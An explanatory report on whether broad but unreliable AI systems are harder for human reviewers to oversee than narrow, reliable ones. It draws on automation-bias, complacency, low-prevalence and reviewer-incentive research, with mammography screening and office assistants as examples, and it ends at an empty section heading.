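# Whether broad but unreliable AI is harder to oversee safely than narrow, reliable AI

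## The two kinds of system and three meanings of "more dangerous to oversee"

Human oversight of AI means that a person, called the reviewer, checks what an AI system produces or does and can correct or stop it. A radiologist who looks over a scan after software has rated it is a reviewer, and so is an office manager who reads a chatbot's draft letter before sending it.

The systems under review range from narrow ones that do one job and seldom get it wrong to broad ones that attempt almost anything, with uneven results. The broad, unreliable systems could be more dangerous to oversee because they make more mistakes. But a person who almost never finds a mistake may stop looking, and so miss the rare mistakes of a narrow, reliable system. Which kind is more dangerous to oversee depends partly on evidence about people and partly on what "more dangerous" means.

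The human-oversight rule in the EU's AI Act, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers of "high-risk" systems to supply them in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. After a postponement, the high-risk requirements take effect on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems inside other products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The maker of a program with one function can probably list its limitations in a few pages, but the list for a general-purpose assistant has no obvious end. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that even developers often cannot anticipate the specific ways such a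 model will fail.

### Breadth and reliability

Vara MG, from the German company Vara, is an example of the narrow, reliable kind. It rates mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on its use at 12 German sites, where 119 radiologists read the images of 461,818 women, 260,739 of them with the program's help. Two radiologists read each woman's images independently, and if either sees something suspicious, a conference of readers decides whether to call her back.

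The program adds a "normal" tag and a "safety net" to this routine. The tag appears in the radiologist's worklist on examinations that the program rates as highly unsuspicious. The safety net is an alert that appears, with the suspect region marked, when the radiologist judges an examination harmless but the program rates it highly suspicious. The radiologist then accepts or rejects the alert.

The other system is a general-purpose assistant like ChatGPT or Claude. It will explain a tax rule, summarise a contract, draft a letter and fix a spreadsheet, whether or not anyone has tested it on that rule or contract.

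A narrow system is one that its makers built and tested for a single task or a small, fixed set of tasks. A broad system attempts tasks in many fields, including tasks for which nobody specifically built or tested it. Defining breadth by what a system attempts keeps it separate from reliability, whereas the better-known definitions make skill part of breadth. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) quotes the AI Act's definition, under which a general-purpose model must be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". An influential scheme by Morris and colleagues likewise counts only the tasks on which a system reaches some target level of performance. Under that scheme, a system that attempts a thousand tasks and fails at half of them is only half as broad as one that succeeds at all of them, and "broad but unreliable" is close to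 a contradiction.

Breadth also comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, presents both Morris and colleagues' two-way split between narrow and general systems and a rival scale from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). That scale runs from 0, no ability in any domain, to 5, the entire suite of human cognitive tasks. Some systems are hard to classify. *Defining AI Agents* gives protein structure prediction as an example of a narrow capability, but Bengio and colleagues class AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose AI, on the grounds that people can adapt such models to other jobs, such as predicting how proteins interact. This report's running examples, a mammogram reader and an office assistant, are far apart on any scale of breadth.

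Reliability is a looser term, which Bengio and colleagues use for the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intended. It covers accuracy (how often the output is right), consistency (whether the same case gets the same answer twice) and predictability (how well a person, or the system itself, can tell in advance which cases it will get wrong). A system's error boundary is the line between the cases it handles correctly and the cases it gets wrong, and reviewers can see this line much more clearly in one system than in another of equal accuracy. From here on, reliability means accuracy unless otherwise specified.

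Even accuracy can seldom be summed up in one number. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* evaluated a mammography program that regulators had already cleared for use. The newest version gave its highest suspicion rating to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had caught, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which come to light between two screening rounds. Some of the interval cancers may not have been visible on the earlier images. Still, the program did much worse on the cancers for which a second opinion would have been most useful than on those that screening had found anyway.

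### Four combinations

Breadth and reliability vary separately, and current systems fill all four combinations, though one of them only in part.

The "normal" tag that an AI program puts on a mammogram is narrow and reliable. Eisemann and colleagues report that, in the group with AI support, the program put this tag on 154,891 examinations, and doctors later confirmed cancer in 20 of them, about one in 7,700. The true number of wrong tags must be somewhat higher, since the count excludes cancers that the radiologists also missed.

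The same program's alerts are narrow and appear unreliable. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them, and 204, roughly one in eleven, led to a cancer diagnosis. A few more may have been right, since radiologists rejected about half of the alerts. This low rate is reasonable because each alert appeared only after a radiologist had judged the images harmless, which removes the easy cases, and because a false alarm requires only a second look while a missed tumour may be fatal. But the program has no single level of reliability for a reviewer to learn. A reviewer can trust it a good deal when it raises no alert, but needs to examine its alerts carefully and reject many of them.

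A general-purpose assistant that people use for whatever comes up is an example of a broad but unreliable system. Bengio and colleagues call the abilities of such systems "jagged", because the same model can answer expert-level science questions and fail at tasks that look much simpler. They list court filings that cite non-existent precedents, and a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. These systems have been improving quickly, so such figures soon go out of date, but the comparison depends on the unevenness of their abilities.

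The fourth combination, broad and reliable, exists only in part. A broad system can be very dependable on a task with clear limits. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of the time that AI saves, tested whether the general-purpose model Claude Sonnet 5.5 could find defects that the experimenters had put into another AI's drafts. When it could make nine lookups, enough to cover every line, it caught the defect in all 25 defective drafts. With one lookup, it caught 32%. Success on one task under one set of conditions doesn't guarantee success on the next, so a broad system's reliability has to be established task by task. Bengio and colleagues conclude that no combination of methods yet ensures the reliability that critical domains require.

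Comparing a broad, unreliable system with a narrow, reliable one therefore varies both breadth and reliability. Suppose radiologists overlook a larger share of a mammogram program's errors than office staff overlook of an assistant's. This could be because the program's errors are rarer, and people in any field find it hard to stay alert for an error that occurs once in thousands of cases. The program's narrowness might play no part, and might even help, since a specialist who checks one kind of output all day learns what its failures look like. To measure the effect of either breadth or error rate, a study has to hold the other fixed.

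### Autonomy is a separate matter

A further property travels with breadth often enough that people mistake one for the other. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to perform actions without external direction or control, and they rate it on its own scale from 0 to 5. Their worked profiles show how loosely it is tied to generality:

| System | Autonomy | Generality |
|---|---|---|
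| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 |
| Waymo (self-driving car) | 4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) | 3 | 3 |

These systems are old by now, but they show that autonomy and generality are separate properties. The most autonomous is a car that can only drive, while the least autonomous is a chatbot with a wide range that can act on the world only through the person reading its replies. Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* also separates autonomy from generality, and adds intelligence as a third property. Aguirre argues for "tool AI", which stays under human control and avoids combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Below, the term is used more narrowly for AI that gives information or proposals and leaves the decision and the action to a person.

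In practice autonomy tends to rise with breadth, because developers take a general-purpose model and connect it to a browser, a mailbox or a company's software. The result is an agent, a system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. In the last two rows of the table, both systems have the same generality, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score the one with tools higher for autonomy and for its power to affect its surroundings. Bengio and colleagues point out that agents' failures can do more harm because people have fewer chances to step in. That problem comes from acting without waiting for approval, not from breadth. An assistant that sends a wrong invoice unasked poses a danger that it wouldn't if it drafted the same invoice for approval, yet it is equally broad in both cases. For a fair comparison, the mammogram program and the assistant should have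 the same autonomy, with a person deciding on each output before it takes effect.

### Automation bias and complacency

A person in that position can still let errors through, mainly because of what researchers call automation bias and complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. Complacency is checking the system less often than its actual error rate and the stakes warrant.

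Two kinds of error result, which Skitka's *Automation*, a report on five studies for NASA, calls errors of commission and omission. In a commission error, the person acts on wrong advice. For example, the radiologist calls a healthy woman back because of a false alert that a closer look would have ruled out, or the manager pastes the assistant's invented court case into a letter. In an omission error, the person misses something because the system didn't flag it. For example, the radiologist misses a tumour because no alert appears, or the assistant's summary of a contract leaves out the penalty clause and nobody opens the contract. A mistaken "normal" tag has elements of both, since it is wrong advice and also fails to flag a problem.

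One of Skitka's experiments measured both. Eighty students flew simulated missions in which they had to respond to 100 events on a map and a set of gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced the events and gave instructions. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six, while students without it missed 0.18. Six other times, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of these. They underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%.

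The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. They did worse on the twelve events where the aid failed, but they more than made up for it on the 88 where it worked. Whether such an aid is dangerous therefore depends on whether we count how often people miss its failures or how many mistakes they make in total.

Researchers define automation bias and complacency differently. Skitka classes both errors as automation bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, use "automation bias" only for errors with wrong advice and treat errors with missing advice as the sign of complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), combines the two in one model based on attention and finds that complacency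 occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) instead distinguishes cases by what the person did with the contrary evidence. In weak automation bias, which the paper largely equates with complacency, the person never looks at the evidence. In strong automation bias, the person sees it and follows the machine anyway. The paper cites a simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of these pilots, 75% complied, while 25% of those using a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

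On their account, missing an error counts as automation bias only if contrary evidence was within reach. The manager who approves a wrong tax explanation, with no evidence at hand to reveal the mistake, is neither biased nor lazy. People can also trust a system too little. Jovchevski and colleagues mention algorithm aversion, the habit of rejecting a system's advice after seeing it fail, even where the system does better than people. A broad system that often fails visibly seems likely to provoke this reaction.

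Complacency, too, can be recognised only against a standard for how much checking is enough. In the German screening study, the radiologists' median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged "normal" and 30 seconds for those with no classification. The shorter time may have been appropriate, because the tagged images were presumably easier and only about one in 7,700 of them had a confirmed cancer. One cannot tell from reading time alone whether the radiologists were complacent. One would also need to know the error rate, the detection rate and how much harm each missed error does.

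### Three measures

Suppose a system handles N cases and gets a share p of them wrong. The reviewer catches a share q of these errors, called the detection rate. The rest are missed errors, which take effect. The letters p and q follow *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), an economic model of how to pay people who correct AI output. In that model, q depends on the reviewer's effort.

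"More dangerous to oversee" then has at least three readings:

- the share of errors missed, 1−q
- the number of errors missed, N·p·(1−q)
- the expected harm, N·p·(1−q)·L, where L is the average loss from a missed error

An invented example shows how far the three meanings can diverge. Suppose each system handles 1,000 cases. The narrow one errs in 1% of them, and its reviewer, who rarely sees an error, catches 30% of the errors. The broad one errs in 15%, and its reviewer, who often sees errors, catches 70%. Each missed error does 10 units of harm if the narrow system made it (a late cancer diagnosis, say) and 1 unit if the broad system did (an embarrassing letter).

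| | Narrow system | Broad system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, N·p | 10 | 150 |
| Errors caught | 3 | 105 |
| Share missed, 1−q | 70% | 30% |
| Number missed, N·p·(1−q) | 7 | 45 |
| Loss per missed error, L | 10 | 1 |
| Expected harm | 70 | 45 |
| Cases read per error caught | 333 | about 10 |

A larger share of the narrow system's errors is missed, but the broad system has more than six times as many missed errors. Expected harm also depends on L. With these losses, the narrow system does more damage (70 units against 45), but the broad system would do more if a narrow error did less than about 6.4 times as much harm as a broad one (45 divided by 7).

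Of the three measures, the number of missed errors makes the broad system look worst. Its reviewer would have to catch 143 of 150 errors, or about 95%, to let only 7 through, as the narrow system's reviewer does. Even if the narrow system's reviewer fell asleep and caught nothing, 10 errors would go through, still far fewer than the broad system's 45. A low error rate limits the damage a poor reviewer can do, because a reviewer can't miss more errors than the system makes. But this depends on the rate staying low and both systems handling the same number of cases, and neither condition is safe to assume. A screening program may handle hundreds of thousands of examinations while an office assistant handles a few hundred letters. If the narrow system handled 10,000 cases and the broad one 1,000, the narrow system's reviewer would miss 70 errors and the broad system's reviewer 45.

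The share of errors missed shows how much protection the reviewer would provide if the system changed. Image classifiers, for example, can fail when lighting or context shifts, which Bengio and colleagues list among reliability problems. If a clinic installs new scanners and the narrow system's error rate jumps from 1% to 15%, a reviewer who catches 30% of errors will miss 105 per 1,000 cases, more than twice the broad system's 45, until they notice the change and start checking harder. A clinic that had tracked only the number of missed errors would not have known beforehand how weak this safeguard was.

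The share missed is also the hardest measure to observe in ordinary work, because an error that everyone overlooked leaves no immediate trace. The 20 cancers behind "normal" tags in Germany are only the ones somebody found, and nobody can compute q without the rest. Experimenters get around this with planted errors, also called sentinel tasks, which they put among the real cases to test or reward the reviewer's attention. The twelve failures in Skitka's simulator and the defects in the AI drafts of *Counting the Bandages* both served as planted errors.

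Expected harm also needs care because L is an average over only the errors that get past the reviewer, which may not resemble the system's errors as a whole. If the reviewer of the assistant's letters catches the absurd errors and misses the plausible ones, the average loss per missed error may be well above the average over all errors. An average also doesn't distinguish a thousand small losses from one disaster when the totals match.

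The last row of the table shows how often the reviewer catches an error: about once every 10 cases with the broad system, and once every 333 with the narrow one, which makes only 10 errors in 1,000 cases. It would be odd if the two reviewers were equally attentive, and for some combinations of checking time and time lost to an error, it would also be wasteful. *Counting the Bandages* gives figures for that choice. In its test, a lookup takes 3 minutes, checking a whole draft takes nine lookups, and an error that escapes wastes 10 hours. A full check therefore takes 27 minutes to guard against a loss of 600, and is worthwhile when more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. The reviewer should check everything from the invented broad system, which has an error rate of 15%. With the narrow system's rate of 1%, a full check would take 27 minutes to avert an expected loss of 6, so a reviewer who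 skips it is not being complacent.

If the loss from an escaped error is ten times larger, as in the invented example, the threshold falls to 0.45%. The narrow system's output then warrants a full check every time, so a reviewer with the same habits and 30% detection rate is complacent after all. This calculation assumes that a full check finds every error, which was true for the AI reviewer in the test because nine lookups covered everything. The assumption fails for mammograms, which two radiologists can study carefully and still misread.

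## Why people miss errors that are rare

In the invented example above, the narrow system's reviewer detected 30% of errors and the broad system's reviewer detected 70%. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, makes the classic argument for expecting such a gap. It discusses industrial plants and cockpits where a computer ran the process and a human operator stood by. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The rest is mostly watching the computer and taking over when it fails, both of which are hard for people to do well.

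Bainbridge cites Mackworth's 1950 vigilance experiments as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Plants can use an alarm instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks, and operators stop monitoring equipment that has worked well for a long time. Some plants made operators keep a written log to force them to look, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

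Taking over from automation is hard because skill fades without use. After a long period of only monitoring, an operator who once ran the process smoothly may overcorrect and make it oscillate. Operators who run a plant by hand also keep track of its current state, and some came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to learn it. An operator who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, which the next generation of operators would not have.

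Even an operator who never got bored or rusty would still face what Bainbridge calls an impossible task. The owners installed the computer because it decides faster or better than a person, so the operator can't check each decision as it is made and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the owners chose the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear how far the operator's judgement of the results can be trusted.

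Bainbridge advised giving operators some hands-on control in every shift, or else simulator practice. The paper concludes that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training. It also rejects deliberately making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it.

Not all of this applies to a reviewer of AI output. Mackworth's half-hour limit concerns a person watching something that hardly changes, whereas a radiologist or an office manager has to decide on one case after another.

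### Steady and changing reliability

Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) measured the effect in 40 people, who flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Each person used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks, while automation managed a set of gauges. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives the details of what appears to be the first of the study's two experiments, with 24 people.

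A pointer on one of four gauges drifted off centre 16 times every ten minutes. Usually the automation caught the fault, lit a red warning light and corrected it within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The experimenters told participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it, but also to concentrate on the other two tasks.

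For some people the automation caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block (87.5%), and for others it caught 9 of 16 (56.25%). For the rest it switched between those two levels from one block to the next.

In the first block, people with steady automation and people with changing automation did about equally well. From the second block on, those with changing automation caught significantly more of the failures. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with steady automation stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off. The people who had had steady automation improved but never caught up. The others had not caught more failures by neglecting their other tasks, since tracking and fuel management went equally well in both conditions.

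The researchers were surprised that the level of reliability made no significant difference. People whose automation failed seven times in every block were no more alert than people whose automation failed twice, as long as the number stayed the same from block to block. The experiment therefore shows that unchanging reliability weakens checking, but not that reliability in general does. Both of the constant levels it tested were also far below those of a good modern screening program. To explain the result, the researchers drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and that each similar encounter then confirms that view.

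The higher detection rate also did not necessarily mean fewer missed errors. Automation that alternated between the two reliability levels failed 4.5 times per block on average, while the steady 87.5% version failed twice. A person who catches 80% of 4.5 failures misses 0.9 per block, the same number as a person who catches only 55% of the steady version's two failures.

Parasuraman and colleagues report that in the 1993 paper's other experiment, where the gauges were the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether reliability was steady or changing. So the faults were easy enough to see, and people had missed them because they were also busy with the joystick and the fuel tanks. This suggests that a manager who skims the assistant's letters between meetings is more likely to miss errors than someone whose whole job is to check them. The result is less reassuring for a radiologist,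 who may do nothing but read images all morning but who faces errors thousands of cases apart rather than several in ten minutes.

The experiment only partially supports the idea that a broad, uneven system keeps its reviewer alert. Its automation varied over time on a single task, while a general-purpose assistant varies mainly from one kind of task to another. As of February 2026, the jaggedness that Bengio and colleagues describe included trouble with counting the objects in an image and with recovering from basic errors in longer workflows. Someone who uses the assistant for many kinds of task sees a mixture of successes and failures within the hour, which is fairly close to the experiment's changing condition. Someone who uses it only to summarise contracts sees the same reliability every day, and its failures at counting objects don't warn them about errors in the summaries.

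Langer's idea also supports the opposite prediction. If people fix their view of a device early, a user who starts with tasks the assistant does well may carry confidence over to tasks it does badly. The 1993 experiment can't show which happens, because it never moved anyone from one automated task to another.

### The low-prevalence effect

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among overlapping pictures of other objects, much as a baggage screener looks for a knife. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of cases that contain the target. For a reviewer of AI output, prevalence is the system's error rate, p.

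One early objection was that people had got into a rhythm of pressing the "nothing there" key and sometimes did so by accident. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let people take back their last answer, and most of the extra misses went away. But many misses remained in later work with harder, more realistic baggage images, which suggests that accidental key presses explain the effect only in easy searches.

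Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare, even in their normal work. In *If you don't find it often, you often don't find it*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

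Do people see less well when targets are rare, or do they demand more evidence before they speak up? Wolfe and colleagues concluded in 2007, after a further series of experiments, that it is the second. Signal detection theory, the standard model of such judgements, makes the difference precise. In this model each case gives the reviewer some amount of suspicion. Faulty cases give more on average than sound ones, but the two bell curves overlap, and the reviewer objects whenever suspicion passes a threshold. Let *d′* be the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. If a missed error and a false objection cost the same, the threshold that minimises mistakes, measured from the centre of the sound cases, is

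*d′*/2 + ln((1−p)/p) / *d′*

The second term grows as errors get rarer. Take a reviewer with *d′* = 3, who always uses the best threshold and sees equally well throughout, and give this person 1,000 cases at different error rates:

| Error rate, p | Share of errors missed | Errors missed | False objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 33 | 33 |
| 15% | 18% | 27 | 16 |
| 1% | 51% | 5 | 1 |

This ideal reviewer misses half of the errors of a system that is 99% accurate, without being tired, bored or careless. Keeping the threshold that suits a 50% error rate would catch about four more errors per 1,000 cases but add some 65 false objections. A low detection rate on rare errors can therefore be sensible when a miss and a false objection are equally harmful. But a missed tumour is plainly worse than a needless second look. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false objection, the best threshold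 at a 1% error rate is the same as the best threshold at a 50% error rate with equally harmful mistakes, and a reviewer who raises the threshold above that level does harm.

In the real data from 2005, as in the invented example, people miss a larger share of tools when tools are rarer, but fewer tools in total. In 1,000 pictures, they would miss about 3 tools at 1% prevalence and 35 at 50%. These results give no evidence that rarity makes a reliable system let through more errors than an unreliable one.

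Trying harder does not seem to help much. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found complacency in both novices and experts and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also affects both groups, and it can affect teams as well as individuals. Training and instructions do not prevent it. These findings count against relying on a second reader who sees the same machine output, or on a notice telling staff to stay vigilant. Bainbridge's call for more training also looks optimistic for monitoring, though training may still preserve the skill to take over.

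The one remedy that worked in the 2007 search experiments was to give people short bursts in which targets were common, with feedback on every answer. They then kept a better threshold for deciding that a target was present through the long stretches where targets were rare. The bursts are a kind of planted error, but they differ from what Bainbridge warned against because the trainer introduces the faults, which need not damage anyone's trust in the machine. An organisation would have to pay for the attention this requires.

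### When errors are common

When a system errs often, its users ignore it or lose more time on its mistakes than they gain from its help. Wickens and Dixon (2007) tried to find the accuracy below which people do better without such an aid. They took 35 comparisons from 16 studies of people working with an imperfect aid and with none, scored each by whether the aid had significantly helped or hurt, and fitted a line to the scores. The line crossed from harm to benefit at an accuracy of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

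The figure has become a rule of thumb, but it deserves less confidence than it gets. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, redid the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They dropped studies without a proper comparison group, added three others, and measured the size of each effect as well as its significance. Using 34 comparisons from 12 studies, they estimated the crossing point at 65%, with a confidence interval from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid did harm, and both came from one research group using very similar flight tasks. Without those two studies, there is no crossing point to estimate, but the general trend that more accurate aids help more remains.

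One of those two studies shows why a single accuracy figure is a poor guide. It compared two aids that were each right 60% of the time. One caught every real event but also raised the alarm in 80% of the cases where nothing was wrong. People using it scored more than two standard deviations worse than people with no aid. The other never gave a false alarm but missed 80% of the real events, and it had no significant effect in either direction. (One would not want to rely on it, but at least it kept quiet.)

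In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley use "disuse" for the neglect of automation and "misuse" for relying on it too much. They write that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers set the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. If one case in a hundred is faulty, and an alarm catches 95% of faults and stays silent in 95% of sound cases, then out of 1,000 cases it will flag about 9 or 10 real faults and about 50 sound ones. About five out of six alarms will be false, even though the alarm is 95% accurate.

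Rein and colleagues examined an air traffic control program that predicts when two aircraft will come too close. With its best settings, on recorded traffic from the Washington control centre, it was about 96% accurate if every pair of aircraft it rightly ignored is counted as a success, and about 19% accurate if those pairs are left out. About one in five of its alerts was right. Controllers generally thought an earlier version gave too many false alarms, and correctly ignoring aircraft 24 miles apart was of little value to them.

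People do not reliably trust an aid the right amount, even when it is good. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants made yes-or-no judgements with help from an aid that also gave a confidence rating. The aid had a *d′* of 3, which corresponds to about 93% accuracy for an unbiased judge. The human-machine teams performed close to the least efficient method the researchers had modelled for combining the two judgements, and participants gained much less from the aid's advice than people working in pairs gained from each other's. The researchers call this strong disuse. People can also rely on an aid too much, which is called misuse. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold for a useful aid at around 75% and notes that people may keep depending on an aid below that threshold even when they would do better to ignore it.

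The invented office assistant's 85% accuracy is above all of these thresholds, but that figure is an average over everything the manager asks for. If the assistant gets 98% of letters right but only 50% of tax questions, it is well worth having for letters and may be worse than nothing for tax. A manager who judges it by its overall record will rely on it too much for tax (misuse) and may rely on it too little for letters (disuse). A narrow system is much less likely to be above the thresholds for some of its work and below them for the rest, though this does happen with the mammogram program, whose "normal" tags are dependable and whose alerts are mostly false.

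The thresholds also come from favourable conditions, since Wickens and Dixon included only studies in which people could see all the information that the aid used and knew that it made mistakes. Someone who asks an assistant to summarise a 60-page contract could in principle check the summary against the contract, but they asked for the summary to avoid reading it.

### How much the machine does, and whether the pattern still holds

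A system's accuracy is separate from how much of the job it takes over. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) looked at the latter in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. At a low degree, a system might only collect and filter information. At successively higher degrees, it also interprets the information, chooses an action, and carries it out.

The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment and correlated the ranks, on a scale from −1 to +1. More automation went with better performance while the automation worked (+0.51), but with worse performance when it failed and people had to do the task themselves (−0.34). More automation also went with a poorer understanding of the situation (−0.29).

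The damage seemed to be concentrated at the step where the machine moves from interpreting information to choosing the action. In the experiments that included this step, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. That is a strong correlation, but it comes from only two experiments, since the others in the group didn't measure what happened after a breakdown. If the result holds up, it matters for the comparison between a program that marks a suspicious region and an assistant that produces a finished letter. A person makes the final decision in both cases, but the radiologist still has to decide what to do about the region, while the manager only has to press "send".

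Researchers disagree about how far these findings apply to real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a critic of their work on automation, have reservations about using such experiments to predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from laboratory results. They would rather develop design principles by observing complex work itself. Most of the experiments described here put students or other volunteers in front of a simulator for an hour or two, with automation scripted to fail at set times.

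Evidence on newer systems is less consistent than the founding experiments. The role of a driver supervising a car that steers and brakes for itself is close to that of Bainbridge's operator, and Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe conflicting results for such drivers. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the system on, but this finding was not consistent. Some found that supervising left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in ordinary driving.

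The German screening study provides a rough check on disuse of a current, routinely used AI system. The program's safety-net alerts were less reliable than the air traffic program's alerts. If frequent false alarms were enough to make people ignore an aid, the radiologists should have dismissed nearly all of the alerts, but they dismissed only half. The alerts appeared in fewer than 1% of the examinations read with the program's help, so false ones only occasionally required a second look at an image that was already on the screen. An assistant that gets half of tax questions wrong interrupts its user far more often, and the user has to look up the tax code to check its answers.

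## What it costs to keep a reviewer attentive

Checking takes effort, and the more accurate a system is, the less often that effort changes anything. An office manager who reads every draft closely will find a mistake in about one letter in seven if the assistant gets 15% of them wrong, but in only one in a hundred if it gets 1% wrong. In the second case, it may be sensible for the manager to start skimming.

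*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) gives a formula for this choice. Suppose a person would get a task right with probability *P*<sub>H</sub> and the AI gets it right with probability *P*<sub>AI</sub>. The person does best to accept the AI's answer whenever

*P*<sub>AI</sub> > *P*<sub>H</sub> − λ/*v*

where λ is the cost of working out the answer and *v* is how much more a right answer is worth to that person than a wrong one. Say the manager would get 95% of tax questions right, the assistant gets 85% right, and a wrong answer costs the manager an hour of trouble. The extra ten points of accuracy are worth six minutes. If working out the answer takes longer than that, the manager should accept the assistant's answer despite being the better judge. But if a wrong answer costs the firm ten hours, the firm would want the manager to spend up to an hour on it.

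This difference in stakes causes the problem. In the model of *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), if the worker and the institution gain and lose the same amounts, access to AI never lowers the quality of the worker's results as the institution measures it. An employer might therefore try to use pay to bring the worker's stakes in line with its own.

### Paying for correct output

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, by Yin, Su and Li, calculates the cost of keeping a reviewer attentive. The reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, at a cost *c*(*e*). The detection rate *q*(*e*) rises with effort and reaches 1 at full effort. If the AI's error rate is *p*, the accuracy of the finished work is 1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)). The employer can't see effort, only whether outputs are correct.

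In a simple case, *q*(*e*) = *e*, effort costs *e*²/2, and the employer pays *R* for each correct output. The reviewer then chooses *e* to maximise

*R*(1 − *p*(1 − *e*)) − *e*²/2

More effort raises the reviewer's expected pay at the rate *pR* and the cost of effort at the rate *e*. The reviewer therefore increases effort until *e* = *pR*, or to 1 if *pR* exceeds 1. To get an effort of 0.5, the employer must pay about 3.3 per correct output when the AI errs 15% of the time, and 50 when it errs 1% of the time.

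The effort itself costs the reviewer only 0.125 in both cases. With the 1% system, the reviewer earns an average of 49.75 per output, but would earn 49.50 by approving everything unread, so nearly all of the pay is for the AI's accuracy.

Yin, Su and Li prove that this happens with any pay that is linear in accuracy, provided the reviewer cares only about average earnings. Sustaining a given effort requires an expected payment of at least *C*/*p*, where *C* depends on that effort. Spot checks don't help, because an employer who verifies one output in ten has to make the reward for each correct one ten times as large.

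They also give a weaker bound for any other pay rule based only on accuracy. The expected payment must be worth at least *C*·log(1/*p*) to the reviewer. This bound still grows without limit as *p* falls, but much more slowly than 1/*p*. When the error rate falls from 15% to 1%, 1/*p* rises fifteenfold, while log(1/*p*) rises only about 2.4-fold.

The form of payment can make a large difference. Suppose the employer pays a bonus of 82 for each batch of 100 outputs with no errors, and nothing otherwise. At a 1% error rate, this also produces an effort of 0.5, but costs about 0.50 per output instead of 49.75. The cost still rises as errors become rarer, however. With the same batch size, that effort costs 5 per output at an error rate of 0.1% and 50 at 0.01%. The scheme is also harsh, since a reviewer who works exactly as hard as the employer wants gets nothing for four batches in ten.

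These results assume that pay can't fall below zero. A fine of 50 for each wrong output would motivate the reviewer as strongly as a reward of 50 for each right one, and the reviewer would pay it on only one output in 200. Few office workers would accept a fine 400 times the cost of the effort involved. A radiologist whom a patient can sue over a missed tumour may already face a similar penalty, so the paradox is probably weaker in professions with personal liability.

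### The contracting paradox

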